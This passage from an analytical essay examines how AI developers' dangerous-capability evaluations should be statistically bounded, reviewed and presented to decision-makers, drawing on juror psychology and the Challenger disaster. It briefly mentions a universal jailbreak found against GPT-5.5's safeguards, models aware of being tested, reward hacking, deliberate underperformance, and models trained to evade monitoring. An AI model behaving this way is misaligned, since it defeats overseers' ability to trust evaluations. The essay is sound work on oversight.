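Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task n times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every trial, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26% after 10 trials, 5.8% after 50, and 1% after 300. A model with a success rate above the bound would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such experiments. When the number of trials, n, is large, the bound is approximately 3/n.

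For its GPT-5.5 system card, for example, OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated attacks and recorded a pass if any attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 failed one scenario, which required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic. No successes in 16 attempts gives an upper bound of about 17% on the success rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who could try ten times would succeed at least once about 85% of the time, so "FAIL" in the table is far from proof that the model can't do it.

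Luck matters just as much near the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's network attack exercises, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 35% chance of failing all ten. If the one successful attempt had failed, AISI would have reported that the model never completed the exercise.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn this reasoning into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper on the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML. The developer first states a success rate that would be too high, then assumes the model reaches that rate and checks whether the results are good enough to reject that assumption. For a limit of 1%, the developer needs 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with one.

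The paper also provides power curves, which show how often a test will clear a model whose true success rate is below the limit. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts is well below a 1% limit, yet it would get through 299 trials without a success only 55% of the time. A developer that wants to avoid false alarms therefore has to plan for more trials than the minimum. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, which checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. When the model truly lacks the ability, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. The developer has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good can produce a reassuring answer by chance.

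The paper also proposes corrections for testing several abilities at once. If a developer tests ten abilities and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each, the risk of at least one such mistake can reach about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the ten tests, which raises the requirement for each from 299 clean trials to roughly 530. The paper applies these tools to published data and finds that several widely cited evaluations ran too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

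The same correction for many comparisons can have the opposite effect in studies of uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A standard trial starts by assuming that the model makes no difference, so the correction makes a real danger harder to detect. A finding of "no significant difference" may also mean only that the trial was small. A developer that wants to claim safety should show that any uplift is smaller than a stated amount.

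Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. This July preprint, from APIsec Research Labs, compares a model that produces harmful output at a given rate with one that does so half as often. AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is hardly evidence at all. Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a developer needs for each kind of claim:

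| What a clean result should do | Harm in 1 of 100 responses | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds that the model is the safer one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Be under 5% likely if the model has this harm rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Raise those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Raise those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examines has 2,100 items, so such sets can support strong claims about common harms but only very weak ones about rare harms. The underlying mathematics, which Kaur dates to 1983, is easy to verify. The harm rates are assumptions, and nobody knows the real rates for catastrophic misuse. For the rarest harms, Kaur advises looking for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

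Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than long lists of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A single failure to break a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, which is as informative as about 4,400 prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. If the campaign breaks 85% of safe models instead of 10%, the ratio falls to 1.5. To know which situation applies, testers need to check that their method can find the ability in a model known to have it, called a positive control. They also need to know how often the method succeeds against acceptable models. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report the resulting success rate.

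All of these calculations assume independent trials. If the 520 prompts came from families of 25 similar ones, even a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family would make them only as informative as about 150 independent ones. If an expert adapts each of a hundred attempts to the previous answer, the attempts count as one trial. Reports can also mix up their units. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed comparison. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers couldn't work out what share of responses were harmful, which is what a user would care about.

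### The system that goes on sale

The right version to test depends on the claim. For a claim about ability, testers often want a version that refuses less than the one customers will get. For a claim about safeguards, they need the final product, because even a small change to a filter can add or remove a weakness.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it depended on safeguards to stop misuse. AISI tested those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past them across many harmful requests, in six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The final configuration arrived too late for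 AISI to verify it.

A reviewer could not cite AISI's jailbreak as evidence that the released product was unsafe, since OpenAI may have fixed the flaw. The reviewer also could not cite AISI's involvement as evidence that the fix worked. That left only OpenAI's account of tests on the final version. Transformer acknowledges that the safeguards may be robust, but objects that the public has only the company's word for it. A threshold review would at least have told the decision-maker that AISI jailbroke an earlier version and has not confirmed the fix.

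Smaller mismatches between the tested and deployed models are common. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the deployed model, and planned to repeat its tests on the final version. A slight difference may not matter much for a test of biological knowledge, but the developer should still have to say what changed and why the earlier result still applies to the deployed model.

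### Putting the assumptions in writing

Much of this is hard to check because developers don't state their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Under their proposal, development of a high-risk system should stop if the developer provides no list of assumptions or the experts find the justifications inadequate.

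The proposal has three assumptions for existing models. Two correspond to the first two items on the checklist, proxy validity and elicitation strength. The third is that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. No test result can establish this, because a test covers only the dangers somebody thought of.

Forecasts about future models rest on seven more assumptions. Developers often look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to show that the precursors must come first, and that the gap is long enough for someone to notice them and stop development. They say nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously.

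The main difficulty with the proposal is that regulators who enforced it strictly would have to halt work on high-risk systems wherever the science of evaluation is immature. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence, and would still want developers to run the tests, because the results are informative even when they can't establish safety. A regulator that isn't prepared to halt development could still adopt the first half of the proposal and require developers to put their assumptions in writing, because reviewers can challenge a written assumption much more easily than one they have to guess.

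OpenAI's playbook lists what a report should disclose but sets no penalty for omissions. The list overlaps with the one in OpenAI's post on shared standards, which covers the system, elicitation, resources and checks. Under the playbook, a report should also describe the tasks and state the claim, which may concern a ceiling on ability, a comparison between systems or the strength of safeguards. It should give the number of attempts, the expected cost of one success where relevant, and how confirmed cases of reward hacking, deliberate underperformance and similar problems changed the score. OpenAI allows exceptions for security and confidentiality.

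The list covers most of the checklist. It includes the number of attempts but not an upper bound on the success rate or a positive control, so a reviewer should add Kaur's questions to it. The requirement to state the claim first is probably the most useful part, because a setup that suits one claim can be wrong for another. For example, METR uses a standard set of scaffolds to compare models fairly, but the same scaffolds may understate what a particular model could do with better tools.

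### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can begin with documents, which take little effort to read and are sometimes enough. If the report says that the testers ran ten trials, the reviewer can tell without access to the model that ten trials can't support a claim of "less than 1%". But for several of the foundations, a document can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

| Foundation | What documents can show | What else the reviewer may need |
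|---|---|---|
| Right ability | The tasks and the argument linking them to the harm | Evidence that scores predict real performance |
| Strong elicitation | Tools, budgets and whether scores were still rising | Access to the model, to try harder |
| Correct scorer | The marking rules and known faults | Raw logs, to mark a sample again and look for cheating |
| Unseen answers | Where the tasks came from and who could see them | Access to the model or its training data |
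| No distortion from awareness | Whether anyone looked for it, and how | Logs of the model's reasoning, and possibly internal access |
| Enough trials | Numbers of trials and successes, and the stopping rule | Raw logs, to find runs that the report left out |
| Right system | Version records and a list of changes | Access to the final system, especially its safeguards |

Raw logs are often the most valuable addition. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by half because people looked at how the model had succeeded, and Apollo found signs of awareness in the reasoning but not in the scores. OpenAI says it has given both organisations access to such reasoning since GPT-5. Raw records are also useful when the evidence isn't a test. For the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a reviewer would want the questions and individual answers as well as the summary.

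Logs from a short test before release have limits too. METR wants to know whether developers are training models to behave well or only to evade monitoring. It says outsiders can't establish this through a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

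## Whether checking foundations first improves decisions

While a reviewer works through these questions, somebody is waiting to make a decision. A company could skip the step, hand its leaders every result along with any doubts about it, and let them weigh everything together. The argument for checking first has four premises:

- Reassuring results often depend on the same foundation, so one flaw can undermine several of them at once.
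- The people who make the decision can't inspect that foundation themselves.
- Evidence goes on influencing people after they learn that it is bad.
- A prior check catches enough flaws to repay its cost.

The argument for checking evidence before a company's board sees the results depends on psychology as well as statistics, because it assumes that bad evidence keeps some influence after somebody exposes it. Otherwise, the company could check at any time and tell the board about flaws afterwards.

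### Five clean results and one flaw

Suppose a developer runs five tests for a dangerous ability. Each test misses 20% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a dangerous model is 0.2^5, or 0.032%.

Now add a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that blinds all of them, such as a scaffold that keeps crashing. The chance that all five miss becomes:

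0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003

That is about 10%, more than 300 times as high. If the developer thought before testing that the model had a 30% chance of being dangerous, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that remains after five clean results:

(0.3 × 0.1003) / (0.3 × 0.1003 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 4.1%

If the tests had been independent, the chance of danger would have been 0.014%. Running more tests with the same flaw would hardly help. After a hundred clean results, the chance of danger would still be 4.1%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the flaw.

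Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of these flaws and never rejects a sound file, and that 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous. About 730 models get five clean results, and 30 of those are dangerous. The reviewer rejects 70 of the 730 files, including 21 for dangerous models. Of the remaining 660 models, 9 are dangerous, or 1.4%. The review has identified 70 models about which the developer knows no more than it did before testing, though it hasn't made any model safer.

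| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance of danger after five clean results | The same, if a reviewer catches 70% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014% | 0.014% |
| 1% | 0.44% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 11.4% | 4.7% |

The table also shows that a developer would gain more from reducing the chance of a shared flaw from 10% to 1%, by using different scaffolds and testers, than from using the reviewer. But somebody would have to confirm that the tests really were different. Outside organisations often test the same pre-release version of a model, so evaluation awareness could affect all their results. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a similar point about AI systems that assess people, such as job applicants. Several indicators may agree only because they share a bias or measurement convention,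 so their agreement is evidence only if there is a good account of why they measure the right thing.

Nobody knows how often AI safety tests share a flaw. The cases in the previous section show that this happens, but the 10% figure is a guess, and the estimated benefit of a reviewer depends heavily on it.

Long arguments are also fragile because doubts about each part compound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case which argues that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment must hold. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be only 70%. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 is about 0.95). They expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future, and harder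 still for a complete safety case.

They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. This works only if the arguments don't rest on the same foundation, so the problem of the five tests applies here too.

### Who can look underneath

Directors rarely have time to read transcripts, and Barrett and colleagues point out that the executives who decide whether to deploy a model may also have a limited technical background.

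People outside the company lack the access they need to check its safety claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe an "evidential inversion" in which AI safety claims become harder for others to reproduce as more depends on them. Developers often release the prompts for an ordinary capability benchmark, but when they claim that outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the protocol or explain why they chose the threshold. These ratings are the researchers' own, and their paper argues for a policy change. They also cite a 2025 index that gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency and found no major developer that adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

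A specialist agency may be in a better position, because it can inspect the foundations itself if it has the raw logs and people who can read them. But its staff will then see the unreliable results along with the reliable ones, and will have to disregard them, as a judge sitting without a jury must disregard evidence after ruling it inadmissible.

### Putting a bad result out of mind

Psychologists have studied that kind of forgetting for decades, typically by having people read about a trial and give a verdict. Some also read inadmissible evidence, followed by the judge's instruction to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 such studies, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the instruction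 did not remove the effect. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes the paper's description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

Judges might be expected to ignore inadmissible information better than jurors do. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. Some judges read a case with a piece of information, and others read it without. In most cases, the judges themselves ruled on whether the information was admissible. Except in the settlement and search cases, the table counts only those who ruled it inadmissible.

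| Information the judges had to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| A $175,000 demand in settlement talks | Average award of $1.4 million | $612,000 |
| A $10 million demand in settlement talks | Average award of $808,000 | $2.2 million |
| The plaintiff's admission to his lawyer that he had no case | 56% found for the plaintiff | 29% |
| The sexual history of the alleged victim of an assault | 49% convicted | 20% |
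| An injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Sentence of 78 months | 85.9 months on average |
| What the police found in a search without a warrant | 24% found that the police had good grounds | 28% |
| A confession the police took after refusing the suspect a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, and the one for fraud convictions is borderline. The two null results are weak evidence that judges can ignore such information, since the search experiment had only a 20.5% chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points. In the case about the admission to a lawyer, 25% of the judges who let the recording in found for the plaintiff, compared with 29% of those who ruled it out. Only 12 judges let it in, but there is little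 sign that excluding the recording reduced its effect.

These experiments probably overstate the problem for AI, because most of the excluded information was relevant. A plaintiff who privately admits that he has no case probably has none, so a judge who ignores the admission makes the verdict less accurate for the sake of another principle, whereas a director who ignores a score from broken software loses no useful information. Wistrich and colleagues report from earlier research that people are better at disregarding information when someone has discredited or at least questioned it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes an experiment in which mock jurors convicted less often when the judge excluded a wiretap as unreliable than when he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally.

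Numbers can influence people even when they carry no information, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues cite, researchers asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above 558 degrees Fahrenheit. Although that number is absurd, these people then gave higher estimates of the real temperature than others did. Similarly, a director who hears that a model solved 2% of a set of dangerous tasks might still give a low estimate of the model's ability after learning that the scorer was broken.

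Newer experiments have produced mixed results. Sandberg and colleagues ran a mock murder trial with 624 participants and found that a defendant's old conviction did not significantly affect verdicts, so the judge's instruction had no clear bias to correct. *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?*, a series of online experiments with 1,432 Americans, also found no effect from prior convictions but a strong effect from a wiretapped confession.

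The influence of reassuring evidence may be especially hard to notice. *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts* (1981) describes an experiment in which inadmissible evidence for the defence made jurors less likely to convict, yet they believed that it had not influenced them. If directors are similar, a company learns little by asking them whether a discredited test still influences them.

None of these experiments involved company boards or AI tests. They give a company a reason to tell its directors about a flaw before giving them the score, but they don't show how much difference that would make.

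Screening can also lead people to give too much weight to the evidence that passes. Steblay and colleagues found that evidence had more influence on jurors when a lawyer objected to it and the judge overruled the objection. A board might likewise treat "passed review" as praise for a test when it means only that the test met a minimum standard.

### Whether the check pays for itself

Suppose the company in the 1,000-model example releases every model whose file is clean and passes review, and holds back the others until it has repaired and repeated the tests. The reviewer reads 730 files and stops 21 dangerous releases, but also delays 49 harmless models. That is about 35 reviews and 2.3 delays for each dangerous release prevented, which is well worth it if such a release could cause a catastrophe, but may not be if the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses the company.

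The result depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. A reviewer who catches 30% of the flaws instead of 70% prevents only 9 dangerous releases, about one for every 81 reviews, and 3% of the models that pass are dangerous. Wrongly rejecting sound files can be worse. If the reviewer catches 70% of flaws but also rejects 20% of sound files, another 126 harmless models have to wait. The share of passing models that are dangerous also rises slightly, to 1.7%, because nearly all the wrongly rejected files were for harmless models.

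Nobody appears to have measured these rates for reviewers of AI safety evidence. METR's staff halved their estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon after reading through its successes, which shows that a review can catch an important flaw but not how many flaws reviewers miss. A developer could find out by planting known flaws in old files and counting how many a reviewer detects.

Reviewers can also use limited time better by choosing what to check first. A defeater is a specific reason that, if true, would break a step in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence in the conclusion, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be true, and how much work it would take to resolve. For example, a reviewer with two days can then start with the scorer that every result depends on.

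Estimating those probabilities takes time too. Barrett and colleagues experimented with using language models in place of human experts in the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily right. Language models with similar training may make similar mistakes, so their agreement could be another case of several results sharing one flaw.

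### Why an ideal reasoner would want everything

The strongest theoretical argument against excluding evidence comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), he showed that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding.

Let u(a, s) be the value of taking action a when the true state of the world is s. Someone who decides without looking at the evidence can expect at best:

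max over a of E[u(a, s)]

Someone who first looks at a piece of evidence e, and then picks the best action in the light of it, can expect:

E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | e]]

The expected value of choosing after seeing the evidence can't be smaller than that of choosing beforehand, because the reasoner can still take the action that looked best beforehand, whatever the evidence turns out to be. It is larger if at least one possible piece of evidence would change the choice.

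Excluding doubtful evidence can lead to a worse decision, as the earlier example of a biology test with a 50% chance of a bug shows. A low score on that test lowers the chance of danger from 30% to about 19%. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do three times as much harm as releasing a harmless one would do good, so that release makes sense if the chance of danger is below 25%. An ideal decision-maker who sees the score will release the model. One who doesn't see it will hold the model back, which is the wrong decision given what the company knew. If the danger were catastrophic, the acceptable chance would be far lower than 19%, and both decision-makers would hold the model back.

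Good's theorem is consistent with withholding a result that carries no information. It is also consistent with checking results first, since an ideal reasoner would also want the information that a result is flawed.

The theorem assumes that the information takes no time, money or effort to obtain or use, and that the decision-maker draws exactly the right conclusion from it. Directors have limited time, and the experiments with jurors and judges suggest that people often can't give discredited evidence the weight it deserves. Good also treats the evidence as fixed, but a developer chooses how carefully to prepare it. A developer that knows a reviewer will exclude badly run tests has a reason to run its tests properly.

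Flagging a defective result rather than excluding it almost completely answers Good's objection, because a decision-maker who receives both the result and a full account of its defect loses nothing. A company that excludes the result assumes that its directors would misuse it.

### Juries, boards and expert agencies

American lawyers have argued for years about whether screening suits decision-makers who are experts themselves. After the Daubert decision, some wanted federal agencies to meet a similar standard when they rely on science, for example to restrict a chemical. In *"Regulatory Daubert"*, Raul and Dwyer (2003) proposed that courts apply Daubert's principles when they review an agency's scientific work. McGarity (2003) opposed the idea in *On the Prospect of "Daubertizing" Judicial Review of Risk Assessment*.

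The main objection is that Daubert protects lay jurors from experts they can't assess, while an agency employs its own toxicologists and statisticians, who can give a weak study little weight. They also judge a body of research as a whole. Critics fear that judges would examine one study at a time, find a fault in each, and leave the agency with no evidence to rely on.

Rejecting every study that is unconvincing on its own can discard evidence that would be strong in combination. Suppose five studies of a chemical each produced a result that is twice as likely if the chemical is harmful as if it is not. If their errors are independent, the five results together are 32 times as likely if the chemical is harmful. Their agreement would mean very little if they all shared the same flaw. A threshold reviewer should therefore reject only results that don't bear on the claim, and leave weak but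 informative ones for the decision-maker to combine.

In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an employment expert testified at an agency hearing about the jobs open to a man claiming disability benefits. She relied partly on her own surveys and refused to hand over the data, which she said came from confidential client files. The Supreme Court held that her refusal did not automatically prevent the agency from relying on her testimony, though an official could take the refusal into account. An AI developer that withholds its logs as confidential would like similar treatment, but a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer.

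Expertise may weaken the case for screening but does not remove it. Courts often apply the rules of evidence more loosely when a judge sits without a jury, on the theory that an experienced professional can sift good evidence from bad. The judges in the experiments by Wistrich and colleagues had years of experience and still struggled. But legal experience differs from knowledge of the subject. A biologist who understands why a test failed may discount its result more easily than a judge who knows only that a rule forbids using it.

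The strength of the objection also depends on who does the screening. Under a regulatory Daubert, a judge without scientific training would screen the work of specialists. In an AI company, specialists would screen evidence for directors, who are closer to a jury. The objection is therefore weak against screening for a board, but strong against letting a non-specialist official withhold results from a body like AISI, whose expert readers need the full record with the defects marked.

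### Delay, and who really decides

Screening takes time. A reviewer may need days to read the logs, and a developer may need weeks to repeat a failed test, while customers go without a model that could well be harmless. If the evidence is a warning, delay can also be dangerous, which is one reason to consider treating warnings differently.

A company can reduce the delay by checking its methods before the tests run. It can also flag a defective result and send the file on as scheduled. But if flagged evidence always arrives on time and the developer that submitted it faces no consequences, the developer's easiest option is to leave the defect alone. A flag therefore needs a deadline for the repair and some consequence if the developer misses it.

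A more serious objection is that screening gives power to a reviewer whose name few people outside the company may know, while directors answer to shareholders, courts and regulators for a decision to release a model. The reviewer can in effect veto the release by excluding the main piece of evidence in a safety case. Letting bad evidence through, meanwhile, gives directors an excuse if things go wrong. A reviewer with a personal stake in the outcome could abuse this power in either direction.

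Flagging leaves the decision with the directors, but they may ignore the flag and later claim they considered it. A company can make this harder by requiring directors who rely on a flagged result to explain in writing why the defect doesn't matter.

There are also options between withholding a result and labelling it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose one for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers who can't show reviewers the evidence for a claim, even in confidence, could still mention the claim as context, but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to specify in advance what follows if the justification for a claim fails: a narrower permitted use, more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of the decisions it affected.

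Restricting how people may use a result is like telling jurors to consider evidence for one purpose only, and the experiments suggest that such instructions work poorly. Juries usually give no reasons, but if a board must list its grounds for releasing a model, a regulator can see whether the restricted result is among them. Wistrich and colleagues noticed that the judges did best in the two cases where a higher court was most likely to review their decision. They offer the prospect of review only as a possible explanation that needs more data, but it is a reason to keep a record that somebody else will read.

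Excluding a result from what a lay board sees makes most sense when the result carries no information, as with the scorer that marked every answer wrong. The reviewer should still tell the board that the test was run but didn't work, so that nobody takes the missing result to mean that the test found no problems. The case for flagging is stronger when the result is flawed but still informative, or when the readers are experts.

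### Writing a flag that people notice

A flag is useful only if it changes the reader's beliefs by roughly the right amount, and general warnings often don't. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory or decisions. Only 6.5% of participants mentioned the warning when asked to summarise the judge's instructions, and 25% didn't remember it even when asked directly. A sentence about "known limitations" deep in a risk report will probably have no more effect.

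A stronger warning can make people distrust good evidence as well as bad. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports a test of the detailed instructions that New Jersey's courts wrote about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. The instructions greatly reduced mock jurors' reliance on weak identifications, but they made jurors more doubtful in general without making them better at telling strong identifications from weak ones. A board that responded to flags in this way would discount sound tests too.

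Giving jurors specific reasons to disregard evidence seems more promising. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better if the judge explains why evidence is inadmissible. Sandberg and colleagues tested a package of four measures: a reason connected to the quality of the evidence, a suggestion that the other side had a motive for introducing it, a promise from jurors at the start to disregard such evidence, and a request for advice to future jurors. In their first experiment, with 322 people, only the full package had a significant effect. In the second, the package reduced convictions compared with a plain instruction, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and the four groups did not differ significantly overall. This is weak support for the package, though giving a reason takes little effort.

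A useful flag would be something like "The search tool crashed on every question, so a dangerous model would also have scored zero." The flag should come before the score, because readers tend to anchor on what they see first.

Directors also need to know how the flags together affect the conclusion. Safety cases usually end in a yes-or-no claim, such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", with no indication of how confident anyone is in it. Barrett and colleagues compare the missing information to a weather forecaster's record. If it has rained on one in twenty of the days she forecast sun, her listeners can be 95% confident the next time she forecasts it. They recommend showing confidence to executives visually where possible, instead of in text. For instance, a diagram of the argument could mark the weak steps and show which conclusions depend on them.

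They also found numerical confidence hard to justify, so a precise percentage could falsely reassure a board. A diagram might do the same if it showed five green boxes but not the single scaffold they all rest on. A company can test for false reassurance as the misinformation researchers did, by asking directors to explain the evidence in their own words and checking whether they mention the flaw.

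## Whether warnings should pass the same test as reassurances

Decision-makers receive warnings as well as reassurances. An outside tester might report that a model helped to plan an attack, or an engineer might say that a safeguard keeps failing. A reviewer who screens both can let an unsound reassurance through or keep a true warning out, and either mistake can lead a company to release a dangerous model. Raising the standard for all evidence stops more unsound reassurances, but it also stops more true warnings.

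### How likely a danger has to be

Suppose that delaying a harmless model costs 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one costs 50. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, delay has an expected cost of 1 − p and release an expected cost of 50p. Delay is the better choice when

50p > 1 − p, or p > 1/51

which is about 2%. The threshold would be 50% only if the two mistakes cost the same. A rule that a danger must be more likely real than not therefore treats a catastrophe as no worse than a late product.

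Suppose that 1% of models are dangerous, and that a test raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Suppose also that delaying a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 50. Among 10,000 models, the test would raise 1,050 alarms, 990 of them false, so an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to only 5.7%. The company should still delay any model that sets off the alarm, because delaying them all would do 990 units of harm, while releasing them all would do 60 × 50, or 3,000. A reviewer who passed on only those warnings that were more likely true than not would withhold all 1,050.

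Rule 702 avoids this mistake because it applies to the method rather than the conclusion. A test with known error rates could therefore pass even if most of its alarms were false. But a reviewer who strictly required the method to be probably reliable could still keep a useful warning from decision-makers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the test is worthless and would raise an alarm for 10% of models regardless of their capabilities. The test would fail the reviewer's standard, yet an alarm would still be three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. That would put the chance of danger at 2.9%, which is enough to justify a delay.

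Wrongly excluding a warning can do 50 times as much harm as wrongly excluding a reassurance, which at most causes a needless delay. This is the basic argument for treating warnings more leniently, but it depends on figures I invented for the example. If a needless delay did 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 9%, and neither warning would justify waiting.

### The night before Challenger

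On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that engineers had warned about these seals the evening before the launch.

The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. They had learned that afternoon that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and on that flight gas had got past the main seals and turned the grease behind them jet black. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold would harden the rings and make them slower to seal, like plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

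Boisjoly's evidence had an obvious weakness. Somebody on the conference call with NASA pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the parts himself and that the damage on the cold flight was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how the rings behaved in the cold.

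Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Earlier that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

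Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to confer. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Mulloy denied that NASA had told the company to reconsider. But Lund testified that the roles had switched: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready.

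Nobody could have met the demand to prove that Challenger's seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, said that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. Statisticians who later analysed the 23 earlier launches estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the launch temperature, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The warning that the joints would fail was therefore probably false on the evidence available beforehand, but it was still an overwhelming reason to wait.

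The reassuring evidence received less scrutiny. Mulloy relied partly on two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked whether these tests had used an actual joint, and he said they had not. The coldest test he knew of that included both the O-ring and the putty protecting it was at 40°F, and technicians had smoothed out the putty beforehand. A threshold reviewer would have asked how closely any of these tests matched the joint that was going to fly.

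The people with the authority to stop the launch never heard about the argument. They were Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's spaceflight programmes, Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Gene Thomas, the launch director. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about the booster recovery ships, but didn't mention the O-rings because he thought his own level of management had resolved the issue. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at five in the morning that there had been a concern and that the engineers had settled it.

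Since July 1985, a formal constraint had required that the O-ring problem be addressed before each launch, but Mulloy had already waived it six times in a row without Moore, Aldrich or Thomas knowing. The booster project didn't classify damage to the rings as an anomaly, so the system that should have reported it to Aldrich never did. The Commission found that as the joint problems got worse, NASA played them down in management briefings.

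The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would have waited, which is easy to say after an accident. But Hardy refused that night to overrule the contractor, which suggests that an unaltered recommendation would have stopped the launch. The engineers only needed somebody to pass on their conclusion with its weaknesses stated, whether or not NASA accepted it.

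### Challenging a weedkiller's bad news

Outsiders can also use the law to demand proof of danger. The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, requires federal agencies to meet quality standards for the information they publish and lets people affected by that information ask for corrections.

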